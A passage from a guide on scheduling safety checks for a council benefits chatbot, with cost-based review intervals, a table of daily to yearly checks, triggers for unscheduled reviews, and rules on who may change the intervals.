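Medicines are also checked between reports. Companies must keep evaluating their products' safety even when regulators no longer require routine reports, and doctors and patients continue to report side effects. A deployer that copied only the three-year interval would leave out these checks, which matter more than the interval.

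### A schedule for the benefits chatbot

The council can use the formula to set a separate interval for each test, running cheap tests more often than expensive ones.

An automatic run of the regression suite might cost £1. If it catches one of the four problems each year, the best interval is 1.3 days, so the council runs it daily. Once a month, staff check 500 random conversations and 50 more in each of the five non-English languages. Checking these 750 conversations costs £1,500, at three minutes each and £40 an hour. If this catches one more problem a year, the best interval is about 50 days, which the council rounds down to a month because a monthly check is easier to staff.

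The other checks leave two problems a year for the full review to find. If it finds each one with probability 0.5, the best interval is about 2.4 months. The other checks lengthen the best interval and the review's misses shorten it, and these effects nearly cancel out. Quarterly reviews cost only about 2% more than reviews at the best interval.

| Interval | What the council checks | Who does it | What leads to further action |
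|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Regression suite, including the suicide safeguard; new complaints | Engineers and the benefits team | An old fault returns, or the safeguard fails |
| Monthly | The 750 conversations; complaints per 1,000 conversations | Benefits advisers who speak the languages | Three wrong answers in the main sample, or two in any language sample |
| Quarterly | Red-team round with old and new scenarios; every register entry; a test report sent through the complaints channel | Red team, head of benefits and risk manager | A new fault, or a risk whose score has risen |
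| Yearly | Planted faults; the estimates of c, r, h and p; talks with residents and advice charities; whether the chatbot is still worth running | Risk manager and director of resources | Reviews find fewer planted faults, or costs have changed by more than a factor of two |

The daily, monthly and quarterly checks cost about £98,000 a year, or 54p per conversation. That is a lot for a chatbot, and the council should compare it with the cost of having staff answer the questions. With the same formula, a shop whose chatbot only gives opening hours could reasonably choose one short review a year.

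Some events require a review before the next scheduled date. Inspectors of bridges and other structures also combine scheduled inspections with triggers. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that, for a single component, inspecting at regular intervals or when the probability of failure reaches a fixed threshold costs about as much as following plans produced by more complicated methods. A chatbot changes less predictably than steel corrodes, so the council uses both dates and triggers.

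| Trigger | Response | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suicide safeguard fails, or a resident may have come to serious harm | Switch off the affected function and investigate | Same day | Anyone on duty can switch it off; only the director of resources can restore it |
| New model version or new tool | Full review, then an extra sample of conversations a week after release | Before release | Head of benefits |
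| Change in benefit rules | New test questions about the changed rules | Before the rules take effect | Head of benefits |
| Five complaints about wrong advice, or an alarm from a monthly sample | Reopen the register entry and order targeted red teaming | Five working days | Head of benefits |
| Incident at another organisation that uses the same model | Try to reproduce it | One week | Risk manager |

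When a trigger leads to a full review, the next scheduled review is due three months after it, since repeating a full review a few weeks later would waste money. A narrow review, such as a test of one changed benefit rule, does not change the scheduled date.

The head of benefits can shorten an interval or bring a review forward without anyone else's approval. Only the director of resources can lengthen an interval, after the risk manager has checked the evidence. This makes it easier to review a service more often than less often, which seems right because the person who runs the service usually bears the burden of reviewing it.

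To move the full review from quarterly to six-monthly, the council requires three things:

- Three years have passed without a new problem that only the full review could have found.
- The most recent planted-fault test found at least 80% of the faults.
- The supplier has not replaced the model during those three years, and the council has not given the chatbot a major new task.

The interval returns to three months as soon as a new serious problem appears. The 80% figure is a judgement, and the three-year figure comes from the rule of three.

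Few suppliers will leave a model unchanged for that long, so the council will probably never qualify. It can still save money by automating part of the red-team round. If automation cuts the cost of a round from £20,000 to £5,000 and the round misses no more faults than before, the best interval halves, and the council can review twice as often for half of what it now spends on full reviews.
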